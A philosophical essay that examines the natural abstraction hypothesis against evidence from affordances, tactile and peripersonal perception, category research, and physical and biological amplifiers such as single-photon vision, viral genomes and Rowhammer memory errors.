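The first two premises resemble views that Seuchter (2020), in *Action-Related Representations*, attributes to researchers on embodied and grounded cognition. They hold that thinking depends on the thinker's physical make-up, and most of those who study grounded cognition hold that the main function of thinking is to guide interaction with the environment. *Perceiving Potentiality* mentions an evolutionary reason for a similar view of perception, that affordances are exactly what an animal needs to know about to survive.

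The first premise is too strong as a claim about all concepts. Astronomers have a concept of neutron stars, which nobody can touch, climb or move. The argument can still succeed for concepts that serve action, and that would be enough to challenge the unqualified version of the hypothesis.

There is also a gap between affordances and concepts. Gibson himself wrote that to perceive an affordance is not to classify an object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall, and somebody can see what to do with it without putting it in any of these classes. An animal might therefore respond to thousands of affordances without having concepts of them. Seuchter tries to close the gap by explaining how concepts of objects could develop from simpler representations that guide action and do not require concepts. If that is right, the body's influence on action carries over into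 concepts, at least at first.

The second premise is the best supported, since Warren's boundaries varied with people's leg length and shoulder width. The fourth premise is harder to assess because affordances can be described in the same terms as any other prediction.

### "Climbable" as a prediction

To judge that a ledge is climbable is to predict that if I try to climb it, I will end up on top. In general, an object affords an action to a body to the extent that

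P(success | do(action), object, body)

is high. Franchak and Adolph (2014) point out that researchers locate the boundary between possible and impossible actions in many different ways, which makes their studies hard to compare. Some use the limit of performance, such as the smallest doorway a person can get through. Reporting the probability itself avoids having to choose a boundary. It also makes Maria's fall much less puzzling. If her chance of success was 98%, one failure is no reason to doubt that she could climb the ledge.

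For stairs, the prediction hardly needs the object and the body separately. To a good approximation it depends only on the ratio of riser height R to leg length L:

P(success | do(climb), R, L) ≈ g(R/L)

The ratio R/L is a summary in Wentworth's sense. If X is the step and the climber together, R/L keeps nearly everything about the two lengths that helps predict a far variable, here whether the climber is upstairs a minute later. It is also far more compact than the code of a lock, and it applies to every staircase.

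Some of these summaries apply even to very different animals. Large and small bumblebees alike turn sideways to fly through gaps narrower than about two of their own wingspans. The critical value for walking people is 1.3 shoulder widths, but in both cases the useful quantity is the width of the gap divided by the width of the animal. Warren compares such ratios to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict when smooth flow will become turbulent in pipes of any size. If turbulence is a natural abstraction, passability is plausibly one too.

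This answers much of the argument from bodies. A person with 80-centimetre legs and one with 95-centimetre legs will disagree about whether a 75-centimetre ledge is climbable, because it is 0.94 of the first person's leg length and 0.79 of the second's. But the same function predicts both results, and each person can learn to apply it to the other. OECS cites evidence that even young children can correctly judge what other people can do. So the two people could easily share the concept "climbable for someone of that size", even though they classify ledges differently.

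### Four blocks, a person and an ant

The answer works less well if bodies differ in form as well as size. Ant keepers often paint the walls of their containers with PTFE, the slippery coating on non-stick pans, so that the ants cannot climb out. Suppose a person and an ant each want to get to the top of some wooden blocks without help. The blocks are either 20 centimetres or 2 metres high, and their sides are either bare or coated with PTFE.

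| Block | Person gets to the top | Ant gets to the top | Chance that a random visitor gets to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, bare sides | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Low, coated sides | Yes | No | 50% |
| High, bare sides | No | Yes | 50% |
| High, coated sides | No | No | 0% |

To tell whether a block can be climbed, the person needs to know its height and the ant needs to know its coating. If all four combinations of height and coating are equally common, knowing whether the person can climb a block gives no information about whether the ant can. Since both have the same goal, the difference comes entirely from their bodies, and no change of scale turns one way of dividing the blocks into the other.

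The last column assumes that the next visitor is equally likely to be the person or the ant. Suppose distant things depend only on whether the visitor reaches the top. Wentworth's predictive criterion averages over nearby variables, which here include the visitor, so a summary can meet it without distinguishing low coated blocks from high bare blocks. But each visitor can climb only one of these two kinds, so each has to tell them apart.

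A defender could reply that who reached the top also matters far away. The summary must then distinguish all four kinds of block, and it contains both the person's concept and the ant's. This repair is fair, but it brings bodies back into the definition, because the far variables now record which kind of body succeeded. Treating the block and the visitor together as X has the same drawback as treating the key and the lock together, because the summary does not specify which property of the block the visitor should check.

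Both sides can therefore accept that an affordance is a prediction. They still disagree about whether a list of good summaries, drawn up without mentioning any body, would include the categories that agents use. Height and friction would probably be on the list, since many kinds of body need them, but the boundary between climbable and unclimbable blocks would not. Two very different agents could then agree about the quantities but build different categories from them. How much this matters depends on whether a mind represents the quantities or the categories first. Gibson expected the categories to come first, because he believed that infants notice what an object affords before they notice its separate qualities.

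Bodies can also shape their surroundings. Gibson observed that people have altered steep slopes by building stairs to suit the size of their legs. A visitor without legs could estimate the length of human legs by measuring staircases in many cities, and would need the concept of a stair to predict where people go in a building. Information about human affordances has spread widely in this way, which fits Wentworth's remark that influential agents can make an abstraction natural by using it. Ants have had less influence on buildings, so what they can climb matters far away mainly to people who keep ants.

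## What people perceive and name within arm's reach

If Gibson was right that people can see what to do with a stone without classifying it, they may use a lot of nearby detail but have concepts for only a small part of it. Studies of touch, sight and movement show what people can respond to at close range, while studies of categories show what they go on to think and talk about. The idea that concepts summarize what matters far away could fit the category studies well but fit the studies of touch, sight and movement poorly.

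### Ripples ten nanometres high

Touch is a good sense for studying detail that does not reach a distant observer because, as *Mechanisms of tactile sensory deterioration amongst the elderly* points out, only touch and taste depend on close contact between the body and a material. Skedung, Arvidsson and colleagues (2013), in *Feeling Small*, measured how fine that detail can be. They made 16 wrinkled surfaces and two blank ones, all with the same chemistry so that people could not tell them apart by material. The distance between ridges ranged from 300 nanometres to 90 micrometres (roughly the width of a hair), and the amplitude, or height, from 7 nanometres to 4.5 micrometres. Participants stroked the surfaces with an index finger, across the ridges, and judged how similar each pair felt.

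The researchers used these judgements to build a map that places surfaces close together if they felt alike. Its two dimensions matched the friction between finger and surface and the distance between ridges. The science writer Philip Ball notes that both relationships are S-shaped, so a given physical difference is easier to feel in the middle of the range than at either end. Participants could distinguish wrinkles with an amplitude as small as about 10 nanometres. Mark Rutland, one of the researchers, said in KTH's *Potential for touch screens found at your fingertips* that a finger the size of the Earth could feel the difference between houses and cars. His comparison is sound, because enlarging a fingertip 1.5 centimetres wide to the diameter of the Earth turns 10 nanometres into about 8.5 metres.

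So people can use near detail thousands of times finer than a hair, but they also ignore much of what they touch. Sahli, Prot and colleagues (2020), in *Tactile perception of randomly rough surfaces*, printed rough samples, varying the layout of the bumps separately from the statistics of the roughness. Participants judged similarity mainly by the fine-scale statistics, and much less by whether the bumps were in the same places.

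Roughness of this kind is like the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable patch of a uniform surface has nearly the same roughness, whatever the positions of its individual bumps. Roughness is therefore plausibly a natural latent, even though it may affect nothing except the finger that touches the surface. So people do summarise what they touch, but a good summary of a surface need not summarise its distant effects.

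One such summary is often not enough. *Tactile perception of roughness, texture, and friction on compliant surfaces* explains that friction is high on a smooth surface, falls as the surface gets rougher and less of the skin touches it, and rises again once the bumps are large enough to deform the skin. A fairly smooth surface and a much rougher one can therefore have the same friction, so a person must feel something else as well to tell them apart.

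### Neurons that respond to things near the body

Around 1980, researchers recording from the premotor cortex of macaques, an area that helps plan movements, found neurons that respond both to touch on one part of the body and to the sight of something near that part. Other groups later found similar neurons in the parietal cortex and the putamen. The region of space that excites an arm neuron moves when the monkey moves its arm, but not when it moves only its eyes. These neurons cover the space around the body that neuroscientists call peripersonal space. *Computational models of peripersonal space representation* (Bertoni, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work.

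Peripersonal space, the space near the body, has no sharp edge. Bufacchi and Iannetti (2018), in *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, argued that responses to an object fade gradually with its distance from the body and also depend on walking, tools, other people and whether the object is attractive or threatening. They proposed that the responses reflect how much it matters to touch or avoid the object.

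Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues, in *Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, which *Nature Neuroscience* published in 2025, turned this proposal into a model with two assumptions. Contact with objects brings rewards or penalties, and agents act to get as much reward as they can. In the simplest version, an object moves down a grid one row at a time towards a simulated limb, and the agent learns by trial and error what each action a is worth in each state s:

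new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Q is the value of the action, r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose contact is worth 1, γ is 0.5 and the agent can only stay still. Staying is then worth 1 if the object will reach the limb at the next step, 0.5 if it will take two steps and about 0.06 if it will take five. If the object is going to miss, staying is worth nothing. The values form a field around the limb that fades with distance, even though the reward depends only on contact. If the agent can also move sideways, the field gets wider.

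Bufacchi and colleagues fitted the model to data from 21 published experiments by eight research groups. They also trained artificial neural networks to move two "body parts" at once. In these networks, the share of units that responded to nearness rose from 28% close to the input to 68% close to the output. When the agent received a tool that extended its reach, the field grew only after the agent had trained with the tool, as happens in living subjects. Such fields also seem to have more than one use. A weighted sum of the activity in a network trained only to catch objects gave a good estimate of the values needed for avoiding them, and of the probability of being hit within three steps.

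These fields are predictions, and they respond alike to many different approaching objects if contact is equally likely and equally soon. A defender of information at a distance can cite both facts. But the event they predict is a touch on the hand a moment from now, which is about as close as a future event can be. The agent has to track where the object is relative to the hand, and few things further away depend on that position.

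It is less certain how far the model describes real neurons. Bertoni and colleagues discuss rival models that produce stronger responses near the body without computing the value of actions. In one, the designers give nearby stimuli stronger connections. In another, the connections start random and strengthen when sights and touches occur together, without any reward. A good fit to the data is therefore not enough to show that the neurons compute these values. Tucciarelli and Longo (2026) also warn of circular reasoning, in which a model exists to generate predictions that exist to validate it.

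*Embodied reinforcement learning in the primate cortico-basal ganglia system* (Giarrocco and Averbeck, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the brain ties value to particular movements. The researchers recorded from eight connected brain regions while macaques learned which stimuli led to a reward, responding with eye movements or reaches. The pattern of activity that represented value was largely different for the two kinds of movement, and much of the information was lost when the researchers used the pattern from one kind to read out value during the other. The experiment did not test near-body neurons, but it counts against the idea that the brain first works out what a thing is worth in general and only then chooses how to move.

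### A slot whose angle the patient could not report

In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman known as D.F. She could still see colours and textures, but she could no longer recognise objects by their shape. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes the tests that made her famous. David Milner and colleagues placed an upright disc in front of her and set a large slot in it at random angles. When they asked her for the angle, her answers had little or no relation to it. But she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot from an arm's length away, and video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it began to move.

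Melvyn Goodale and colleagues then asked D.F. to match the slot's angle by turning a plaque in her hand while keeping her arm still. She could not, so her trouble was not just in finding words for angles. Yet she posted the same plaque accurately. If the plaque fits only when it is within ten degrees of the slot's angle, posting it requires log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits about the slot. D.F. could use that information to guide her hand but not to report the angle.

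Milner and Goodale explain this with two visual pathways, a ventral one for recognising things and a dorsal one for controlling movements. D.F.'s damage was mainly in the ventral pathway. She can shape her grasp to an object she cannot recognise, which *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) counts as key evidence for the theory. People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the dorsal pathway, show the opposite pattern. According to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, they can fluently describe what they see but have severe difficulty acting on it.

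*Sharing the World* recounts an experiment by Thomas Schenk that suggests a different account of D.F.'s abilities. She could judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger, but she did badly when she had to judge which was nearer to a cross. This was true whether she responded with a movement or a judgement. Perhaps she had kept information about where things are relative to her hand and lost information about where they are relative to each other. The evidence from D.F. is limited to one patient, and *Pointing in Visual Periphery* cites scans showing that the cortex is also abnormally thin in part of her dorsal pathway, which makes it harder to credit her success to an undamaged system.

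On either interpretation, she used the slot's angle to guide her hand although she couldn't report it, so a person can use detail about nearby objects without having access to it in thought. Schenk's interpretation also suggests why some information is easier to share. Everybody who can see the cross understands "next to the cross" the same way, but "left of my finger" is of little use to somebody whose finger is elsewhere.

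*Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* notes that D.F. grasped objects well whatever their shape, but was poor at choosing the best part to hold for using them. This limit bears on concepts because picking up a hammer requires only information about its size and position, while picking it up by the handle, ready to hit a nail, seems to require some knowledge of hammers.

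### Chairs, furniture and kitchen chairs

A kitchen chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture, but most people call it a chair. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) asked what is special about this middle level, which they called the basic level. They gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels of generality, from nine families such as furniture, tools and birds. Twenty students saw each name and wrote down every attribute they could think of, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. After seven judges corrected the lists, furniture had no attributes left. Tables, lamps and chairs had 7.0 on average, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs had only slightly more, 7.8.

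In the second experiment, the researchers collected 200 sets of written descriptions from students, who had three minutes per name to list the muscle movements they make when they use the object. A movement counted as shared if at least four of the twenty students who saw a name described the same body part doing the same thing at the same point in the sequence. Bending the knees to sit down, for example, was a different movement from bending them to put one's feet on a desk.

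| Family | Movements shared for the whole family | For basic categories (such as chair) | For narrower categories (such as kitchen chair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tools | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

The students were imagining their movements, so the researchers also had a class watch people sit on a chair, eat grapes, put on a sock and hammer in a nail. For three of the four actions, the class's descriptions included every movement the students had imagined, plus a few finer ones.

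Shapes followed the same pattern. In 15 of 16 basic categories, the outlines of objects in the category overlapped more with each other than with outlines from the rest of the family. When the researchers averaged the outlines of two objects from the same basic category, such as two chairs, students could name the result 78% of the time. When the outlines came from two different kinds of object in the same family, such as furniture, students named the family no better than chance unless they recognised one of the objects.

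Rosch and colleagues explain these results by the structure of the world, in which attributes come in bundles. Creatures with feathers usually have wings, for example, and things that look like chairs are usually good to sit on. They conclude that the world contains "intrinsically separate things", which is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. But their bundles include near detail, such as the way the knees bend, and an attribute can be part of a bundle without mattering far away.

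"Chair" is also a useful summary for someone at a distance. A person in another room who hears that there is a chair in the hall can predict that a tired visitor will be able to sit down, without knowing the chair's exact height. Both accounts therefore predict a word like "chair", and the experiments can't distinguish between them because attributes, movements and shapes all pick out the same level. Rosch and colleagues left open whether material attributes or actions are more fundamental.

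People's knowledge may affect where the basic level lies. Based on anthropologists' work on plant and animal names, Rosch and colleagues expected the basic level to be trout, oak and sparrow, but for their students it was fish, tree and bird. They wondered whether a fish expert would know enough about trout, bass and salmon to have a lower basic level. Language may also matter. Malt (2014) notes that distinctions such as bowl and plate, or arm and hand, seem self-evident to English speakers, but other languages often divide things up differently. People with similar objects and similar hands can still have different named categories.

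### Things to save from a fire

Some categories are not based on the bundles at all. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, which might include the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. A dog has far more in common with other mammals than with a stereo. These things belong together because they are "invaluable", as OECS puts it, and what counts as invaluable depends on the household.

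Barsalou compared nine familiar categories, such as fruit and furniture, with nine unusual ones, such as ways to escape being killed by the Mafia. Twenty students named the first four members of each category that came to mind. The 80 answers for each category included, on average, about 20 different ones for a familiar category and 37 for an unusual one. On average, 84% of students gave the most common answer for a familiar category and 56% for an unusual one. Students evidently had stronger links in memory from "fruit" to "apple" than from "ways to escape" to any particular way.

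Yet 24 other students agreed just as well about which members were good examples of the unusual categories as they did for the familiar ones. Twelve of them rated members from 1 to 7, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.56 for unusual categories and 0.50 for familiar ones. The other twelve ranked the members, with a similar result. So people can put together a category they have rarely or never thought about and still judge consistently which members are good examples. Barsalou chose the unusual categories by intuition, though, and a few, such as things that can float, depend more on a physical property than on a goal. He drew conclusions only about some unusual categories.

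These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every category people reason with is a summary supplied by the environment. They are easier to reconcile with the idea of a limited stock of reusable concepts, because the fire category can be built from other concepts. Somebody who already has the concepts of a dog, a blanket and a fire can build it in seconds and forget it afterwards. An agent that learns its goal late could do the same if it has stored enough about each object to know what burns, what it can carry and what it would miss.

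When a goal comes up often enough, its category can get its own word. One of Barsalou's unusual categories was "plunder taken by conquerors", for which English already has the word "plunder". Another example is "kindling", which covers dry twigs, old newspapers and birch bark, things with little in common except that they help to light a fire. Barsalou expected frequently used categories of this kind to become as well established in memory as familiar categories.

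### Skills and named concepts

A perceptual skill lets a person act on a distinction while the thing is present. A named concept lets the person report the distinction, reason about it when the thing is absent and teach it to somebody else. D.F. had the skill to post a card but could not report the angle. The people who stroked the wrinkled surfaces were in between, since they could report that two surfaces felt different but had no name for the difference. The cook with the butter has both the skill and the named concept. The cook can write "browned butter" in a recipe, but the apprentice has to learn at the stove how the butter looks and smells a few seconds before it burns.

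This weakens the objection from close work, because D.F. shows that a person can sometimes succeed through skill alone. Part of what the surgeon knows about finding a vessel may be such skill, although "vessel" itself is a named concept that surgeons teach.

Wentworth's example of the baby and the apple and his claim about human-compatibility both suggest that he meant to predict named concepts. If the hypothesis covers only those, fine touch and near-body neurons are not counterexamples. But it is also about other kinds of mind, including trained networks, whose internal representations need not have names. For that part of the hypothesis, the detail that guides a hand is relevant evidence. A defender cannot fairly cite words as confirmation and dismiss this detail as irrelevant without first saying whether the hypothesis is about named concepts or internal representations.

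Words should fit the distance account better than manual actions do, because speaker and listener usually stand in different places, and the listener will often act hours later or in another town. A word spreads only if many people in many places can use it, which favours words for information that is still useful at a distance. For example, whether a door opens inwards or outwards matters to everyone who reaches for the handle but to hardly anyone across the street, and English has no common noun for either kind. Instead, people put "push" or "pull" on the door, where those opening it need the information.

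If this reply is right and communication filters out near detail, a dictionary would look like a list of distant summaries even if its users' minds were full of near detail. The match between words and the distance account would then be evidence about how words spread, but much weaker evidence about how people think.

The filter also doesn't remove everything that requires contact. English has "rough", "sticky" and "slippery", and trades add their own words. *Introduction of a New In-Situ Measurement System* mentions "velvety" and "froggy" as terms for the feel of surfaces, which designers of products such as car interiors would like to tie to physical measurements. These words describe close-range properties that people everywhere encounter. There is no word for the height of the ripples on one particular sheet of resin, or the angle of one particular slot, because nobody else will encounter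 them. A detail seems to get a word when many people encounter the same sort of detail, as with the pins in locks, even if each instance can be perceived only up close. One way to check would be to compare how people in a trade talk at a shared bench with the instructions they write for strangers. If distance limits what people can usefully say, the instructions should contain far fewer words for near detail, even when the strangers do the same work with the same tools.

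## Agents as amplifiers of microscopic detail

A genome, an instrument or a computer circuit can, like words, make a tiny local difference matter far away. An amplifier is a system that uses a supply of energy to turn a small difference into a large or widely copied one, as a hearing aid uses its battery to make a faint sound loud. Agents build amplifiers and choose what to put into them, so they help decide which information reaches distant places. This is awkward for a theory that derives agents' concepts from that information.

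### Amplification, chaos and copying

Chaos also makes small differences large. *Optimized measurements of chaotic dynamical systems via the information bottleneck*, a 2023 paper, describes a chaotic system as one that creates information at a steady rate from infinitesimal scales. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked why this doesn't mean that the balls on a billiard table measure one another extremely well.

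Wentworth answered with a simpler system, whose state is a single number written in binary. An observer sees only the first 10 bits. Those 10 bits depend on the first 11 bits of the starting state at the second step, on the first 12 at the third, and on the first 100 by step 91. Ten bits can't store 100 bits separately, so the system must combine them. Wentworth mentions that a visible bit could, for example, be 1 if an odd number of the 100 starting bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

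Flipping any starting bit then flips the visible bit, but an observer who doesn't know the other 99 learns nothing about the one that flipped. Let B be one hidden bit, R all the other hidden bits and Y what the observer sees later. If the hidden bits are fair and independent, then

chaotic mixing: I(B; Y) = 0, although I(B; Y | R) = 1

perfect amplification: I(B; Y) = 1

An amplifier carries one particular difference outward in a form that the observer can read without knowing R. This is unusual. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator* considers a randomly chosen function with a million input bits and one output bit. Somebody who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits typically has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output. Almost all functions are like this, so a process that delivers one chosen bit intact needs an explanation, such as a designer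 or natural selection.

Passive copying also preserves a chosen difference but does not enlarge it. A key pressed into wax leaves a mark the size of the key. Light reflected from the key carries its shape further, but the light gets fainter as it spreads, until a camera can no longer detect the shape. An amplifier can restore the signal as often as necessary because it draws energy from elsewhere. This is consistent with the Telephone Theorem because the amplifier adds no information about the source. It keeps some of the detail near the source from fading, which raises the information-by-distance curve at long range.

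### Seeing a single photon

A photon of blue-green light has an energy of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Pressing a button with half a newton of force over two millimetres takes a thousandth of a joule. A person who presses the button because of one photon would therefore act as an amplifier, using about 2.5 million billion times the photon's energy.

The first stage is in the rods, the retinal cells that people use in dim light. A photon changes the shape of one pigment molecule. In the simulations of *A quantitative account of mammalian rod phototransduction with PDE6 dimeric activation*, this molecule activates about 84 molecules of another protein before it switches off. Those molecules activate an enzyme, and the current that flows through the rod in darkness drops by about 4–5%, according to *Implications of dimeric activation of PDE6 for rod phototransduction*.

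Researchers disagree about whether one such signal can affect what a person reports. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) tested three men in a light-proof chamber. Their light source produced photons in pairs. One photon of each pair went to a camera and the other towards the subject's eye, so the researchers could later pick out the trials with exactly one photon. In each trial the subject heard two sounds about 0.8 seconds apart, judged which one had come with light, and rated his confidence. Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 met the single-photon test.

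The subjects were right in 51.6% of those trials (P = 0.0545). Only about 6% of the photons would have produced a signal in the retina, so even somebody who noticed every signal and guessed the rest of the time would have been right only 53% of the time. When the subjects were highly confident, they were right 60% of the time (P = 0.001). An answer that is right 51.6% of the time carries only about 0.0007 bits about which sound came with the photon.

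Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, argue that people cannot perceive single photons. If the brain had access to every photon signal, it should be easier to tell a dim flash from darkness than to pick the brighter of two flashes that differ by the same amount of light. All five observers found it harder. Recordings from primate retinas showed the same pattern in the cells that respond to increases in light, and the best-fitting model requires at least two photon signals to coincide within a pool of about 2,000 rods. The team also reports that people did no better than chance in a nearly identical repeat of the 2016 experiment with more trials, though the full results were still in preparation.

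Whether people can perceive a single photon is still an open question. Van der Reep and Löffler (2025), in *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments*, describe the single-photon result as challenged, while *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) accepts it. The evidence for single-photon perception is weak, because the main result was marginal and the repeat with more trials did not reproduce it.

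If Kilpeläinen and colleagues are right, the retina discards most single-photon signals to remove noise. Vanderleek (2025) explains in *One photon in a sea of darkness* that a molecule of the rods' pigment activates without light only about once in a thousand years, but the eye has so many of these molecules that they produce a few tens of false signals every second. An amplifier that passed on all of these signals would make us see flashes in the dark, so even an amplifier that nobody designed has to be selective.

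People can also get around the limits of their eyes. Vanderleek describes a detector in Löffler's office, costing about €5,000, that turns each photon it registers into an audible click. Even wrapped in a dark blanket, it clicks 100 to 200 times a second. Anyone in the room can hear the clicks, and someone could send a recording anywhere. So information about single photons can reach distant places, whether or not the eye can detect them, if somebody wants that information enough to buy a detector.

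### A few letters of a genome

Genetic detail is easier to amplify because living things already copy it. The virus that causes Covid-19 has a genome of about 30,000 letters. In early 2020, a variant with the letter at position 23,403 changed from A to G spread around the world. Specifying this change among all possible single-letter changes takes log₂(30,000 × 3) ≈ 16.5 bits. A single letter of the genome weighs less than 10⁻²¹ grams, and the change could easily have died out with the first person who carried it. By the middle of the year, most of the viruses that laboratories sequenced had the change.

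The virus did the first part of this amplification by using the energy of infected cells to copy the letter, which it would have done even if nobody knew about genomes. Laboratories did the second part. To sequence a virus from a swab, they usually first multiply its genetic material in a reaction that can nearly double the number of copies each cycle. Thirty perfect doublings turn one molecule into about a billion. After the laboratories published the sequences as text, researchers on other continents could use that one letter to follow the variant.

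Plant breeders have amplified a genetic detail without knowing what it was. In 1966 the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released IR8, a rice variety with short, stiff stems that didn't fall over under the weight of the grain. The stems are short because 383 letters are missing from one gene. Breeders and farmers spread short rice across Asia, copying the deletion on a huge scale, but researchers did not identify it until 2002. Until then, people had a concept only of its effect, which any farmer could see in the field. Breeders can now test a seedling's DNA for the deletion instead of waiting for the plant to grow.

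In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that sequencing also helped change concepts. In his account, once biologists could read genetic code, the evolutionary tree became the natural way to classify animals, so for most of their purposes a whale is better thought of as a mammal than as a fish. "Fish" is still more useful for predicting the shape of its body. But Linnaeus used anatomy visible to the naked eye to class whales as mammals in 1758, two centuries before anyone could sequence DNA, so amplification cannot be the whole reason for that change.

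### How Rowhammer breaks an abstraction

Computer memory usually works by keeping small differences from spreading. Each bit is a charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks away. cyber.wtf's *Row hammer the short summary* (2016) explains that the chip therefore refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. In a refresh, a circuit senses whether each cell stands for a 0 or a 1 and restores the charge to its full value. If a cell has lost a tenth of its charge, the refresh replaces it and no trace of the loss remains, so programmers can ignore electric charge.

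Rowhammer makes the same refresh circuit amplify an error. Course slides from MIT explain that memory cells sit too close together for complete electrical isolation, so when a program reads one row, the neighbouring rows also become slightly active and vulnerable cells in them lose a little charge. One read does no harm, but if each takes 50 nanoseconds, a program has time for 1.28 million of them between refreshes. If a cell loses enough charge in that time, the refresh circuit senses the wrong value and writes it back at full strength, using power from the chip's own supply.

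From there the error can travel as far as any other bit. It might change only one pixel in a photograph, but if it falls in the table that controls which memory each program may use, it can give an attacker control of the whole computer.

Manufacturers tried to restore the abstraction by adding circuits that detect frequently accessed addresses. According to Google's *Introducing Half-Double* (2021), researchers got past this defence in 2020 by distributing their accesses, and in 2021 others carried out an attack from JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Engineers had also thought the effect reached only the two adjacent rows, until Google's technique flipped bits one row further away.

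A reader raised Rowhammer in response to *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Part of the answer is that Wentworth's criterion averages over nearby things, including what other programs are doing. Ordinary programs almost never read one row a million times in a sixteenth of a second, so on average the exact charge in a cell gives no information about distant events beyond the bit it encodes. An attacker searches for the rare pattern of accesses that makes this average misleading, so the bit is a good summary of the cell only as long as nobody has found a reason to amplify the details it leaves out.

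### Who decides what travels

The idea that organisms amplify small events goes back at least to the 1930s, when the physicist Pascual Jordan developed an "amplifier theory" of life. According to McFadden (2018), in *Paper on history of Quantum Biology by me and Jim Al-Khalili*, Jordan held that living things have a unique ability to bring quantum effects into the large-scale world. *A Quantum–Classical Model of Brain Dynamics* still counts quantum amplification among the effects fundamental to the brain. But Scholes and Fleming (2026), in *What is quantum biology?*, list how quantum function might be amplified to large scales as one of the field's open questions.

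Natural abstractions face this difficulty even if Jordan's quantum claim is false, because it requires only that some systems make small differences large, as viruses and memory chips do through ordinary chemistry and electronics. Which local details reach distant places then depends on which amplifiers exist and what they amplify. People decide part of this when they choose which virus to sequence or where in the sky to point a detector. So which information is far-reaching depends partly on agents, and could differ if their interests were different. If a theory explains concepts by this information, its explanation also depends partly on the agents' interests.

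A defender can reply that amplifiers carry very little of the microscopic detail. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, and specifying their state takes roughly 2 × 10²⁶ bits. At 100 billion bits a second, a link would need more than 60 million years to transmit a single snapshot of that state. So nearly all microscopic detail will stay where it is, whatever agents do, and a small summary will still hold the information relevant far away.

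Agents can amplify almost any particular detail, but only a minute fraction of all detail, and physics does not determine which fraction. This limit makes the choice of what to amplify more important. In 2021 a commenter on Wentworth's plan for testing the hypothesis made a related point about summaries that are still too large for a mind to handle. The best lossy compression depends on what you value, while the best lossless compression does not. The commenter suspected that concepts formed under pressure to compress with loss might be less unique, and the same should be true of details that people select for amplification.

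### The last tree on Earth

The same commenter proposed that influential agents can make an abstraction natural by using it, which Wentworth accepts. The commenter also argued that a concept such as justice probably depends on people's innate social instincts and their evolutionary history, so it is less likely than "tree" to be a natural abstraction.

Wentworth replied with the example of the last tree on Earth to show that an abstraction can become natural in this way even without agents. The only relevant difference between the last tree and a tree in a forest is how many copies of its sequence exist elsewhere. Trees spread their sequences across continents long before anyone had a concept of DNA, so a theorist who knew nothing about biologists could have predicted that tree DNA was worth having a concept of. The example is therefore a better defence than it first appears, because it shows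 that some amplification happens independently of the minds whose concepts the theory is meant to explain.

Some doubt remains about what counts as far away. In another exchange, Wentworth said that even a single strand of DNA might be a natural abstraction if it persisted for a long time. The last tree might live for centuries, and its DNA sequence would persist with it.

### Whether the reply is circular

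The commenter's point about agents is harder to use as a defence. Suppose people attend to some detail because it helps them up close, and then record it, teach it and build machines around it, so that it reaches distant places. If the detail then counts as a natural abstraction, and people's concept of it counts as a successful prediction, the reasoning is circular, because the detail spread through the attention people were already paying to it. Almost any widely shared concept would pass this test, since people who share a concept talk and act in ways that spread it.

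The reply does explain why newcomers would learn a concept that others already have. A visitor from another planet would have trouble predicting where people build courts and prisons without a concept of justice. The same is true of a child who grows up among people with that concept, and a player on the shared pixel board similarly learns to track the rim because the other player cares about it. The detail already had far-reaching effects before the newcomer arrived, so the explanation is not circular. But it doesn't explain why the first people formed the concept, or why they formed that one rather than another.

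Money works in a similar way. Each person accepts it because other people do, which explains why a new arrival should accept it too, but not why one society used cowrie shells and another used silver. If concepts spread through the same kind of feedback, two civilisations that never met could amplify different details and each end up with concepts that are natural in its own world. The reply would then keep the link between concepts and far-reaching information but lose some of the convergence that made the hypothesis interesting.

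Wentworth could answer that agents do not choose at random. He agreed with the commenter that most goals depend on the same aspects of most systems, so different agents may have reason to amplify similar things. Any civilisation that suffers from viruses, for example, has a reason to sequence them. This is plausible for broad kinds of detail, but it would mean that usefulness determines the concepts, and that information is available at a distance partly because it is useful. The rice deletion also shows that people can spread a detail without having a concept of it.

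### What an independent test would need

An independent test would first have to establish which information reaches far, without considering the agents' concepts or relying on amplifiers they chose. For some historical cases, researchers could date when a detail first became widespread and when people first had a concept of it. Tree DNA was widespread many millions of years before people had a concept of it, whereas the code of a particular lock became copyable because a locksmith already had a use for it. The distance account would gain support if most concepts followed the spread of the information they summarise, especially where people had no earlier use for that information at close range. But writing is itself an amplifier, and the surviving records favour concepts that people wrote down.

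An experiment could better separate the effects of a detail's usefulness from the effects of its spread. Suppose artificial agents learn in a simulated world whose objects have four hidden details of equal size, equally easy to observe. The researchers randomly choose which details help with a task at close range and which a fixed amplifier broadcasts to distant parts of the world. The agents cannot alter the amplifier. The two simplest accounts, one based on usefulness and the other on spread, then disagree about two of the four details.

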